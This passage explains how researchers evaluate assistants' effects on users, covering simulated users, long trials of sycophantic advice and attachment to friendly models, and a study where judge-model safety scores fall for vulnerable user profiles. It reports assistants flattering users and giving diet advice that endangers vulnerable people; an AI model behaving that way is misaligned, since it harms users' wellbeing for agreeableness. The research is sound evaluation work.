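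Researchers can sometimes study these effects without recruiting people. Chat logs show how people use an assistant, but they rarely show what caused a later change in a user. With simulated users, researchers can test situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as a teenager becoming attached to a chatbot. These tests can show what the assistant would do, but not how a real teenager would be affected.

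Trials that follow users over many conversations are even slower and more expensive than tests of a single conversation. The trial of sycophantic advice ran in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 people to have 20 conversations of five to ten minutes each, or between 3,000 and 7,000 hours in total. A company that releases a model every few months can't wait for such a trial each time.

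A partial answer is to study a behaviour instead of a particular model. Kirk and colleagues measured how people responded to different degrees of friendliness, on a scale where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the friendliest version. Attachment was highest at about 0.5. They then had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 other models to 100 test prompts, and placed the typical model of 2025 at 0.28. A developer could place a new model on the same scale without recruiting participants. The judge model's score is useful because a trial has already measured how the behaviour affects people. The method assumes that a given degree of friendliness has much the same effect in a more capable model, and researchers would need to recheck this from time to time.

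### Scoring advice without knowing who asked

The average effect in a trial can also hide harm to a few people, and so can a score for a single reply. Suppose someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the assistant suggests eating a little less and exercising more. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

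Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, a study presented in 2026, used this example and measured how much such circumstances matter. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a profile. People with professional experience in health or finance had written the profiles, which covered matters such as income, debt, illness and social support. These are the averages across the three assistants:

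| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The score without a profile could be accurate on average but badly wrong for some users. If 90% of the people asking for health advice had low vulnerability and 10% had high vulnerability, the average score would be 0.9 × 5.3 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 5.1, the same as the score without a profile.

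Users may solve only part of the problem by mentioning their circumstances. When Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but scores with and without the profile still differed by about one point. Users' choice of facts didn't seem to explain this gap, since the five facts that people thought they were most likely to mention were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant to safety.

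The size of the gap is uncertain because no experts checked the judge model's scores. A judge model given a profile that mentions debt, illness and isolation may mark down almost any advice. The study also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each subject area. A developer could test whether the judge is too cautious by asking clinicians to score some of the same replies, with and without the profiles.

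An assistant can get a low score without having made a mistake, since it may have had no way of knowing about the anorexia. Developers could therefore have the judge model score each reply twice. It would first use the profile to estimate how safe the advice is for that person. It would then use only the conversation to assess whether the assistant responded sensibly to what it knew, including whether it should have asked a question first. If the teenager mentioned the treatment on the fourth turn of a longer conversation, the assistant would then have good reason to withdraw the diet it had suggested on the first.
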